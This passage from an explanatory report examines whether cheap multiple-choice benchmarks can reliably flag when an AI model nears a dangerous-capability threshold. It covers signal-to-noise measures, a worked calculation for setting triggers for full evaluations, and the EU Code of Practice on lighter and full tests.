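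The guide defines signal-to-noise as the average score divided by the standard deviation between seeds, whereas Heineman and colleagues put the difference between models in the numerator. Under the guide's definition, a four-option benchmark on which every model scores 25%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, has a ratio of 25 and passes, even though it cannot distinguish the models. Excluding it requires the separate rule about chance. A written benchmark with an average of 4% and a standard deviation of half a point has a ratio of 8 and fails, although it might separate good recipes from bad ones. This suggests that Open Evals is right to make an exception for written tasks.

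These criteria help developers find cheap benchmarks worth validating. None of them measures agreement with written answers, so a benchmark can meet them all and still measure something else.

### Lighter tests and capability thresholds

AI companies and regulators also use thresholds, such as the level at which a model could give substantial help with a cyberattack. A cheap test can show when a model may be getting close to one. But the developer needs to know how far the predicted score could be from the true one, which a high correlation alone doesn't show.

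Suppose the threshold is a written score of 40, the cheap test predicts 34, and earlier prediction errors had a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true score is above 40 is 6.7%. If missing the threshold is 1,000 times as bad as running an unnecessary full evaluation, the developer should run one whenever this chance exceeds 0.1%, which happens when the prediction is above about 28. If the score could also rise by 5 points before the next cheap test, that cutoff drops to about 23.

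In practice, developers would have too little data to estimate such a small probability. Even if none of 30 independent predictions were a serious underestimate, the true rate of serious underestimates could still be almost 10%. The calculation mainly shows that the trigger for a full evaluation should be well below the threshold.

Falsely low readings matter most for thresholds, even if they are rarer than falsely high ones. A falsely high reading leads to a full evaluation, which corrects it, but a falsely low one usually leads to no further test, so the mistake can go unnoticed while the developer trains the model further or releases it.

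A safety margin does not help if a model has not yet learned to answer with letters, because the model will score at chance, which is below any reasonable trigger. Developers can add very easy questions, such as the test about the colour of corn, to check whether the model can use the format. If the model fails these, its low score does not measure the dangerous capability.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for both lighter and full tests. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points early on, then complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists light evaluations among the Code's measures for continuous risk management. Developers can follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI law or show compliance in another way,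 according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that companies will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A low multiple-choice score would rarely do that, because a model can have an ability and still do badly on multiple-choice questions that test it.

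Full evaluations also have to bring out what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring companies to minimise the risk of underestimating a model and to match the abilities of people who might misuse it. Methods include giving the model tools, fine-tuning it, and allowing it more computation for each answer. A multiple-choice test of a base checkpoint normally uses none of these methods, so it can give a low score to a model that would be dangerous with the right tools and training.

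A cheap test can have consequences before a model is released. The *Code of Practice*, as reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online edition (2025), commits companies to using their risk assessment to decide whether to continue developing a model. If a cheap test delays the full assessment, it can delay that decision too.

For companies that follow the Code, METR (2025) has drafted a template framework that defines trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations. It also calls for safety margins and for methods that avoid underestimating a model. Running some full evaluations at set amounts of training compute or on set dates, regardless of scores on the cheap format, would protect against that format failing unnoticed.

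There is little direct evidence on how well cheap formats would work for this purpose. Hangya and colleagues left out safety-related benchmarks because they considered their models too small for them, and they say that converting those benchmarks to cheaper formats would need separate study. Until someone has compared the formats on models near a threshold, a high score on a cheap format is a good reason to start a full evaluation early, but a low score is not a good reason to skip it.
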